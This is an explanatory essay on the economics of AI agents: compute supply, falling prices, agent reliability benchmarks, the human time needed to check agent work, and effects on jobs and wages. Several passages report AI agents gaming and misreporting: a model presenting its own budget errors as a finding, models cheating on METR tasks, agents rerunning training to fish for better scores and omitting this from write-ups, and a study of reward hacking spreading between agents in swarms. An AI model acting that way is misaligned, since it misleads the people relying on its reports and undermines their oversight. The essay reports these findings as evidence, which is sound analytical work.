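The companies building data centres have kept up their spending so far. Stewart reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment accounted for almost 40% of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025.

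Dean expected worldwide spending on AI data centres to reach $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. If their recent growth continued, the leading developers would be earning about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Since a data centre lasts several years, that revenue could plausibly pay for the buildout. But if growth slowed to a doubling each year, Anthropic and OpenAI together would be earning only about $240 billion a year by then, and investors would have good reason to cancel later projects.

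#### Training and research

AI companies also need chips to develop new models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 44% of its computing capacity for inference. Dean expected the share of capacity serving outside customers to fall from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027, as research took up more of it. Li and Bye's 20% is within Dean's range.

Some of the chips that companies keep for research will also run agents. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. Dean nevertheless projected that research agents would use only about 6% of a company's capacity, even in late 2027. More agents would produce more ideas than the remaining chips could test, so a company would do better to use that capacity for experiments.

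Power shortages and the use of chips for research could together reduce Li's total. If only half the chips had power and 44% of their capacity ran models for users, the range of 30 to 170 million frontier agents would shrink to about 7 to 37 million. Both assumptions are illustrative, but neither is extreme.

### How fast is the same work getting cheaper?

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard AI tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

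In January 2025, OpenAI released a version of its o3 model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that GPT-5.6 Luna achieved the same score less than 18 months later for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop in cost.

The price of a given level of AI capability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye found that the price initially fell by 66% a quarter, slowing two years later to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra for it until competitors catch up.

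Customers save much less by other measures. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses about 21,000 posted prices for some 3,200 models and finds that prices, adjusted for quality, fell by about half each year (0.73 log points). The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, and the extra tokens cancelled out the lower price per token.

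Part of the difference comes from what each study measures. Roodman follows the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, and a buyer gets the full saving only by switching whenever a cheaper one appears. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including customers who stay with a familiar or more expensive model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) add in *The Price of Progress* that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, so top scores can be misleading about what a dollar buys.

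Zhu's index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Excluding those with signs of contamination (models may have seen the answers in training) barely changed the ranking of models but shifted the price trend by 0.49 log points a year.

These measures imply very different numbers of agents. Li's chips could run 30 to 60 times as many agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro as on Claude Fable 5. The table shows how long the cost of Fable-level work would take to fall by the same factor at each rate.

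| Measure | Fall per year | Time to fall 30- to 60-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman, average | 13-fold | 1.3–1.6 years |
| Roodman and Bye, two years after a level is reached | 4.7-fold | 2.2–2.6 years |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 4.7–5.6 years |
| Zhu, per completed task | none | no end in sight |

If Roodman's average is right and lower prices reflect lower computing needs, agents as capable as Fable 5 could be as cheap in early 2028 as DeepSeek agents were in late 2026. The count of nearly 2 billion would then apply to much better agents. At Zhu's rates, this would not happen until the 2030s, if at all. The rate for real agent work is probably between the two, because a company can switch models for routine tasks but will often pay for the best one when mistakes are expensive.

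### The case for a shortage

If token traffic keeps growing 10-fold a year and inference capacity 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply will rise about 2.9-fold each year. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic had already cut usage limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for chips as exceeding supply.

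Heavy users show how much further demand could rise. According to reports cited by Epoch AI, some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If every programmer who uses AI daily used tokens at the rate reported for either company, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. With long inputs, the chips could generate 500 million a second, which might not be enough.

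The lower end of that range may be too high. Epoch AI assumed that Meta's models wrote one token for every 25 they read, which gives about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. If they wrote one for every 99 they read, as OpenRouter observed for agents, the figure would be about 240,000.

When demand would catch up with supply depends on how much spare capacity exists. The following rough calculation, which is not Epoch AI's own, starts from 5 billion tokens a second, assumes 128 input tokens for each output token, and divides the capacity by the resulting 39 million output tokens. The number of years is then:

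years = log (capacity ÷ demand) ÷ log (10 ÷ 3.4)

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Capacity ÷ demand | Years until demand catches up |
|---|---|---|
| All GB200s and GB300s run Kimi K2.6 | 13 | 2.4 |
| The other 60% of the world's AI computing power works equally well | 32 | 3.2 |
| Only 44% of capacity is used for inference | 14 | 2.5 |
| Models cost 3.75 times as much to run as Kimi K2.6 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

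The last row approximates a frontier model. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit, while Kimi's developer charges close to cost.

The last row suggests a shortage around mid-2027, counting from spring 2026. Better cache reuse would delay it, by about 1.2 years if the gain matched the 3.7-fold one in WEKA and Nebius' test. Shortages at busy times would come earlier, because traffic varies a lot during the day.

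In a shortage, the price of the largest models would rise, and companies would save them for work that justifies the cost. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon. The number of agents could keep growing, but more of them would run on cheap models.

### The case for a glut

Li and Bye's revenue calculation points the other way, because at today's prices customers would have to spend several times as much as the current revenue trend implies. Falling prices make that level of spending harder to reach. If the price of a task drops 13-fold in a year, customers have to buy 13 times as many tasks, or move to more valuable ones, to keep spending constant.

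So far, customers seem to have taken most of the benefit of cheaper AI as better models. Revenue at the leading developers has been growing about fivefold a year and token traffic about tenfold, which suggests that revenue per token halves each year rather than falling to a thirteenth. This comparison is only approximate because the two figures cover different groups of companies. A glut becomes more likely if customers stop finding the improvements worth paying for.

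Supply may also be growing faster than Epoch AI assumed in May. Li later put the growth in agent work at 4.6-fold over the latest year. At that rate, the figure in the last row of the table would rise from 1.2 years to 1.7.

A shortage of computing capacity and a shortfall in revenue could happen at the same time, because every chip could be in constant use for work that earns too little to cover the chip's cost. In its argument for a shortage, Epoch AI counts tokens regardless of what people pay for them, and some of those tokens go to free services or cheap subscriptions. Li and Bye assume today's API prices in their argument for a glut.

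Token traffic cannot keep growing 10-fold a year while capacity grows three- to five-fold, so its growth must slow or shift to smaller models. For frontier agents with long contexts, a shortage in 2027 looks more likely than a glut, because spare capacity is small under realistic assumptions and a lack of power could keep many of the new chips out of use. The risk of a glut is greater afterwards, when data centres ordered during the shortage begin to open.

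## Is an hour of agent work worth an hour of human work?

Comparing agents with full-time employees by hours alone assumes that an hour of agent work is worth an hour of human work. Agents can be much faster than people, but they fail at many tasks that employees do routinely, and somebody often has to check what they produce. A rough formula, which is the author's own, combines these effects:

human hours saved per agent-hour = v × (p − k)

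Here v is the number of hours a person would need to do the work that an agent attempts in one hour, p is the share of attempts good enough to use, and k is the time a person needs to check an attempt, as a fraction of the time they would need to do the work.

Suppose an agent works ten times as fast as a person, and checking its work takes a person a tenth as long as doing it. If 70% of the agent's attempts are usable, each agent-hour saves six human hours. At 16%, it saves 36 minutes. At 5%, people lose half an hour, because checking takes longer than the work it saves. This calculation slightly understates the savings because it treats failed attempts as worthless, when repairing a poor draft is often quicker than starting again.

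### Speed and price

The value of an agent-hour can change a lot from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares two of the company's models on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well agents use ordinary computer programs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task, while the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes (the times are simulated). If the score is the share of tasks completed, Sol would finish about one task every two hours and Astra about one an hour, so the same number of agent-hours would produce about twice as much.

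Some of the best models are slow and expensive. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O’Shei (2026) cites Artificial Analysis measurements in which Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. That is about $35 an hour, far more than the $2 to $7 in hardware costs estimated earlier for a Fable 5 agent, and enough to make failed attempts expensive.

### How often is the work good enough?

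On 17 November 2026, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a test of six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong reports that none of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

Epoch AI had published a similar test of six models in October. In another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each model attempted each task once, without human help.

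Epoch AI graded the results against the criteria it would use for an employee. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). But Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it, so the score does not mean that the models could do 65% of the work.

Some of the mistakes would be hard to spot in a finished report. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

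An agent can suddenly become much more valuable once its work meets the required standard. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that work.

Other tests cover a wider range of work. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an agent's work on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and web apps, with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives recent results. ORGWorld tests agents in simulated nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and they have to follow an organisation's rules (EconoTimes, *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*, 2026). The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes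 a benchmark of 91 office tasks. Mercor, which hires experts to train and test AI models, has written new tasks for GDPval, a benchmark of office work in 44 occupations.

| Test | Best result | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own work, October (Hong and colleagues) | 65% (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | Average share of criteria met |
| Remote Labor Index (Center for AI Safety) | 15.8% (Fable 5) | Projects at least as good as the professional's |
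| ORGWorld (EconoTimes) | 69.6% (Fable 5.2) | Simulated workdays completed |
| 91 office tasks (The Decoder) | 3% (Fable 5) | Tasks fully solved |
| GDPval with new tasks (Mercor) | 65.3% (Fable 5) | Overall score |

Much of this spread comes from differences in scoring. The 3% and 15.8% results are the closest to p in the formula, because they count only work that somebody could use as it stands. Both are for Fable 5, which Anthropic has since improved on. Progress has been fast, as the best agent matched professionals on only 2.5% of projects when the Remote Labor Index began. The choice of model also matters a great deal, since 13 of the 18 models in ORGWorld completed fewer than 20% of their workdays.

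Scores on public tasks can overstate a model's ability. Grok 4.6 scored 86.0% on the original GDPval tasks but 61.8% on Mercor's version. Fable 5 fell only from 78.6% to 65.3%, which moved it from last to first among the five leading models Mercor lists. Developers may have tuned the other models more closely to the public tasks, although the new tasks could also be harder.

Even a high score on unseen tasks would not show that agents could do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and mostly self-contained. An employee also has to work out what needs doing and keep track of it for months. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found that Fable 5.2 often performs like a human expert but still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. He adds that these gaps are harder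 to describe now that simple errors no longer explain them. They are presumably also harder for an employer to predict.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

Epoch AI used METR's software tasks to estimate OpenAI's workforce. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains that METR first has people do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. METR then gives the tasks to a model and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the 50% time horizon. This length is measured in human working time, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may need much less than ten hours itself.

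Success half the time is a low standard for most jobs. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14.5 hours, but its 80% horizon at only about an hour. METR derives both estimates from a logistic curve of success rate against task length. Extending that curve to 95% gives a horizon of about three minutes. The 95% figure is the author's own extrapolation, and a few faulty tasks could distort it badly, but it shows how quickly the usable task length shrinks when the work must be more reliable.

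METR's test is nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR (2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks in January and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Cheating has made the results even less certain. In June 2026, METR published three estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of them robust. An employer who cannot detect cheating would be similarly unsure what an hour of agent work is worth.

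### Can agents carry out a research project?

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can take a research project from the first idea to a working result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. They had to invent a method of post-training, the stage that improves a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

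Neither agent came close to matching the paper's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method slowed training. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier techniques rather than found a new one. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. Sol didn't mention its own reruns in its write-up. Epoch AI's staff had to check every result, which took up some of the time the agents were meant to save.

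Newer models had probably seen the paper during training but still failed to match it, so carrying out an idea was hard even when they didn't have to invent it. But the evidence comes from a single paper, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

Agents do much better when they have only part of the project to do. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models chose the experiments for a fixed research problem, and a separate coding agent ran them. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts across the eight tasks and compared the models with the best human attempt at each. Claude Opus 5.5's experiments used computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. For this kind of work, an agent-hour may well be worth more than an expert's hour.

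### Two very large runs

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The agents produced a computer-checked proof that, under a smooth outside force, the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", giving infinite speeds. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

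The same month, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that the new system's function was still unknown. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

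At 2,000 hours per working year, the Navier–Stokes run used 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years, and the enzyme search used about 20,000, or ten working years. These figures are weak evidence of how long people would have needed. Mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for decades without settling it, while many of the agents may have spent their time on approaches that failed.

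Elapsed time is easier to compare. The run used 10,000 agents for four days. No employer could hire 10,000 mathematicians and get the answer that quickly, but 10,000 agents are well under 1% of the few million that probably run at once today. At the estimated hardware cost of Fable 5 agents, the whole run would have cost about $2 to $6 million.

### Why doubling the agents does not double the output

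Some steps in a project cannot begin until others have finished. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows how much this limits the gain from working in parallel:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

N is the number of agents, and s is the share of the work that has to happen in sequence. If a project would take one agent 1,000 hours, 50 of them in sequence, s is 5%. A team of 100 agents would finish it in 59.5 hours, about 17 times as fast as one agent. A team of 10,000 would still need just over 50 hours, about 20 times as fast as one agent. If all the agents stay on the project throughout, the larger team uses about 84 times as many agent-hours to finish about nine hours sooner.

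By the same formula, a team of 10,000 agents is busy at least half the time only if sequential steps are at most about 0.01% of the work. Searching DNA databases can come close to that, because each agent can examine a sequence without waiting for the others' results. Most office projects and whole economies have far more steps that depend on each other.

Agents working separately also repeat each other's work. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and 500 give a 99% chance. Another 500 attempts add less than one percentage point.

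Copies of the same model do not make independent attempts, because they share the same gaps in knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. If there is a 30% chance that a problem is beyond the model, no number of copies can raise the chance of success above 70%. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* gives an example from mid-2026, in which an agent used 763 million tokens and $630 of computing power on the hardest tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam and succeeded only 2.9% of the time. Newer models have since done better, and extra copies of the old ones might never have matched them.

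Experiments add delays that extra agents cannot remove. If a project needs ten experiments in a row and each takes a week, it will take at least ten weeks. In AI research, experiments also use chips that could otherwise run agents. Choosing better experiments therefore helps more than proposing more of them. At the efficiency Sherburn measured for Opus 5.5, a project would need fewer than half as many hours of experiments as one led by the best human expert.

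### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that work together can share useful results, but they can also spread reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Sumer Vaid studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026). Vaid ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, with about 20,000 agents in total, and registered the plans in advance.

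Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop agents from cheating later, and those that had started cheating continued on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

In these experiments, agents could cheat and could see each other cheating, so cheating rates in ordinary work may be much lower. A company could reduce the risk by keeping its agents apart, but then they couldn't build on each other's results and would duplicate more work. Given Vaid's findings, letting agents check one another is also risky, at least when the checkers can see that others have cheated.

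### How much human time does checking take?

If a person has to check a fixed share of what agents produce, human time limits how many agents are useful. Let c be the hours of checking that each agent-hour requires. A full-time employee works 40 hours a week and a nonstop agent 168, so the number of agents that one person can cover is:

agents per checker = 40 ÷ (168 × c)

The table applies this to the numbers of agents in Li's estimate.

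| Checking per agent-hour | Agents per checker | Checkers for 30 million agents | For 170 million | For 1.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.24 | 130 million | 710 million | 8 billion |
| 6 minutes | 2.4 | 13 million | 71 million | 800 million |
| 36 seconds | 24 | 1.3 million | 7 million | 80 million |
| 3.6 seconds | 240 | 130,000 | 710,000 | 8 million |

The first row is less extreme than it looks. If checking work takes a tenth as long as doing it, an agent that does ten hours of human work in an hour needs an hour of checking for every hour it runs. At that rate, even 30 million agents would need more checkers than the United States has knowledge workers. For nearly 2 billion agents to be useful, people would have to leave almost all of the agents' work unchecked, or find ways to check it that take much less human time.

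The savings for each worker are also limited, because the person has to check every attempt and do the task themselves when the attempt is unusable. The average human time per task is therefore 1 − p + k of what it was before, where p is the share of attempts that are usable and k is the time a check takes as a fraction of the time the task takes a person. If 70% of attempts are usable and a check takes a tenth as long as the task, that is 0.4, and the person gets through 2.5 times as many tasks. Adding more agents does not change this. Even if every attempt were usable, checking them all would limit the gain to tenfold.

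Better models raise p, but they may also make checking slower. The Decoder reports that in the test of 91 office tasks, weaker models overlooked files or returned unusable results, errors that are easy to notice. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader could find only by comparing several sources. If p rose from 70% to 90% while checking time k doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, human time per task would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. If k stayed at 0.1, it would fall to 0.2.

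Checking a random sample takes less time, and it works best when a problem is widespread. If 2% of outputs involve cheating, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one case. At 44%, the rate Vaid found among agents with a cheating neighbour, a sample of 50 is almost certain to include one. A sample is much more likely to miss rare errors, including serious ones.

Some organisations already say they lack the staff to check every AI task. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a person involved in every task "untenable" after cuts to staff and resources. He would instead give agents minimal access and monitor the network continuously (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed and wanted people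 to stay involved. Armed forces face an even harder choice when a person must approve the use of a weapon.

Checking takes much less time when a computer can do it. Linford (2026) reports in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* that Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, had a prose draft of more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages an hour, one person would need over 12 years of full-time work to read it. But the proof also existed in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that version passed within hours. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*.

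A computer can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the last, but people still have to make sure that the proof is of the statement they meant. When an OpenAI model solved the Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium Prize problem, physicists the company had chosen examined and endorsed the Lean version, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unpublished. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, sees checking as the new bottleneck. Software tests can similarly catch many errors in code, though agents sometimes cheat on them. Nobody has a comparable tool for a research report or a graphic design, so the time people need to judge such work will limit how many agents they can use for it.

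## What would many more agents do to jobs and wages?

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and study automation one task at a time. Agents can replace people in some tasks and make human work on the remaining tasks more valuable, because each hour of it then helps produce more. They also make the product cheaper, so customers may buy more of it. Employment in an occupation rises or falls depending on the balance between these effects.

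### A worked example: software developers

The figures in this example are invented. A developer costs an employer $60 an hour and works 40 hours a week, spending 24 hours writing and testing code and 16 hours talking to users, deciding what to build and repairing live systems. If agents take over the coding and the developer spends 4 hours a week checking their work, the same amount of software needs 20 hours of human time. If the agents cost $240 a week, the total weekly cost falls by 40%, from $2,400 to $1,440.

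If competition forces the employer to pass on the saving, customers will buy more software. How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, written ε below:

employment after ÷ employment before = h × c^(−ε)

Here h is the human time per unit of software and c is the cost per unit, both as fractions of their old levels (now 0.5 and 0.6).

| Elasticity of demand | Software sold | Developers employed |
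|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 29% | down 35% |
| 1 | up 67% | down 17% |
| 1.36 | doubled | unchanged |
| 2 | up 178% | up 39% |

Customer service probably belongs near the top of this table, because people seldom call a company more often when answering calls gets cheaper. Software may be nearer the bottom, since many businesses would commission more programs if the price fell. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* compares human work to coal, which people ended up using more of because demand for it was elastic, and argues that employers likewise want more human work when AI assists it.

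Elastic demand protects workers only while they still do a substantial share of the work. Suppose better agents, costing $480 a week, cut the developer's part from 20 hours to 24 minutes. The total cost drops to $504. With a demand elasticity of 2, customers buy almost 23 times as much software as they did originally, but employment is still 77% below its original level. An occupation can therefore grow for years as agents improve and then shrink quickly, so growth today is weak evidence that its jobs are safe.

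### Why an agent's cost can cap a worker's pay

An employer choosing between a person and an agent will compare their costs, including the cost of mistakes. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves a formal version of this, in which an employer who minimises costs moves work to the AI once its risk-adjusted cost is lower than the person's. Where an agent can fully replace a worker, the worker's pay cannot stay far above what the same work costs from agents.

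The previous section's formula for the human time saved by one agent-hour, v × (p − k), gives a rough estimate of this ceiling. As before, v stands for the agent's speed, p for the usable share of its attempts and k for checking time. A person and an agent cost the same when:

wage ceiling = price of an agent-hour ÷ (v × (p − k))

Claude Fable 5.2 cost about $35 an hour in Artificial Analysis' tests. Suppose an agent at this price works ten times as fast as a person, and a person can check each attempt in a tenth of the time they would need to do the task. If 16% of attempts are usable, the wage ceiling, above which the agent is cheaper than a person, is $58 an hour. Most employees earn less than that. If 70% are usable, the ceiling is under $6. That is below the minimum wage in most rich countries, so employers could not legally cut pay enough to keep people competitive with agents, and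 would cut jobs instead. If checking uses up all the time the agent saves, there is no ceiling.

The ceiling falls as AI gets cheaper, but estimates of how fast that happens differ widely. A $58 ceiling would drop in a year to about $28 at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate and to $4.50 at Roodman's average rate. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. If that continues, only better or faster agents would lower the ceiling. In the example, raising reliability from 16% to 70% cuts the ceiling tenfold even with no change in price.

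A shortage of chips would raise the ceiling. AI companies can charge whatever the computing capacity would earn in its next best use, which in a shortage is well above the cost of the hardware. Workers whose jobs require frontier models would benefit from the shortage, at least while it lasted.

### Where the ceiling does not apply

Customers sometimes want a person to do the work. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives entertainment, professional sport and companionship as examples. In other cases the law requires a person, as when a doctor has to sign a prescription. Plumbers and nurses are safe because their work needs hands as well as judgement, and an agent cannot do it without a capable robot.

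None of this guarantees enough jobs. A law that requires a doctor's signature doesn't require the doctor to spend as many hours on the work behind it, so one doctor with good agents might do the work of several. People who lose office jobs will also compete for the remaining work, which lowers pay there even if agents can't do that work. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the workers whom AI replaces all move into building AI, but real employers may have far fewer such openings.

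A common argument is that people would still have work even if agents were better at everything, because chips are limited and it makes sense to use them where they add most and leave other work to people. This reasoning about comparative advantage is sound, but it does not establish how much the remaining work would pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for pleasure, but far fewer than before the car.

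### Restrepo's model of work after full automation

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, has worked out what would happen if the ceiling applied to everyone. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from a simple equation for each kind of work:

work done = human labour + computing power ÷ α

The number α is the amount of computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, including physical work that computers do through machines, and that total computing power grows without limit.

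The model then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay at a fixed level without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, because a human workforce of fixed size would otherwise slow the rest of the economy. People may keep some of the supplementary work.

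Workers still earn something in this economy, because each one saves computing power that has other uses. Their pay settles at the value of the computing power needed to replace them, or below that in supplementary jobs, since employers would automate those jobs if they paid more. As computing power grows, labour's share of income approaches zero. If computers could do three times as much work as all people together, workers would receive at most a quarter of total income. At 99 times, the limit would be 1%, although pay per person need not have fallen.

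Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. His argument is that a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce exactly what they used to. If they could earn more there than in the wider economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy is already efficient. The result covers the sum of all wages, so individual workers can still lose heavily.

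How quickly workers lose pay depends on what is holding automation back. If computing power is scarce, wages in the economic model change gradually as workers move out of automated tasks. If automation requires a better algorithm, employers adopt it as soon as it works, and pay drops suddenly for anyone whose last remaining task it can do. Both patterns could occur at once. A chip shortage in 2027 would slow the automation of work that requires frontier models, while routine work could be automated within months once a cheap model could do it well enough.

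#### Replies to the model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain in *Discussion*, a formal reply to Restrepo. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already benefit from a great deal of it. Going from partial to full automation could lower their pay, and wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Thompson and colleagues also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop paying people what their work is worth.

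The proof about total wages also fails if production needs other scarce inputs, because a zone without AI would have to compete with AI companies for land and energy. Restrepo concedes this but expects AI to expand the supply of these inputs. *Wages under superintelligence* argues that if AI gets more out of every machine and building than people can, it will outbid them for equipment, and they will earn only what they can make with their bare hands. One reader replied that this ignores customers who prefer things made by people.

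Another reply, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), questions whether machines will ever do all physical work. It divides output between cognitive and physical work, with exponents of 1 − β and β. If people remain essential for the physical part, their share of income settles at β, however much computing power exists. With β at 0.3, workers would keep 30% of a growing economy. This result follows from dropping one of Restrepo's assumptions, so the disagreement is more about what robots will be able to do than about economics.

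*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages can rise forever if there are always more complex tasks left for people, but they collapse if human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it. Wages can also fall before that point if automation frees workers faster than investment creates the equipment and workplaces to employ them. This would be most likely if the number of agents grew very rapidly.

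Thompson and colleagues expect automation to be slow. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than automation for many computer-vision tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. They also show that improvements in microprocessors had slowed sharply by 2018. These are weaker reasons to expect slow automation of office work, because the world's capacity to run agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year.

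### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence so far comes from ADP, a US payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, then divided the ranking into five groups.

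Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

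Employers produced this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at applying codified knowledge, such as that in textbooks and written procedures, than the tacit knowledge people gain through practice. New graduates have a lot of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge.

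#### What usage data add

Anthropic publishes an index that matches conversations with its Claude models to the tasks of different occupations and records whether users hand the task over or work on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over. Their employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower with an increase of one standard deviation in this kind of use. Where people mostly worked with the model, young people's employment showed no such decline, and for workers aged 41 to 49 the same increase was associated with growth about 2.4 points higher.

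The task-based account predicts this pattern, but the index covers only one company's users and doesn't measure what employers do with other models. Much AI use is also unrelated to jobs. In a study of ChatGPT consumer accounts that OpenAI published with academic economists in September 2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

#### Is AI the cause?

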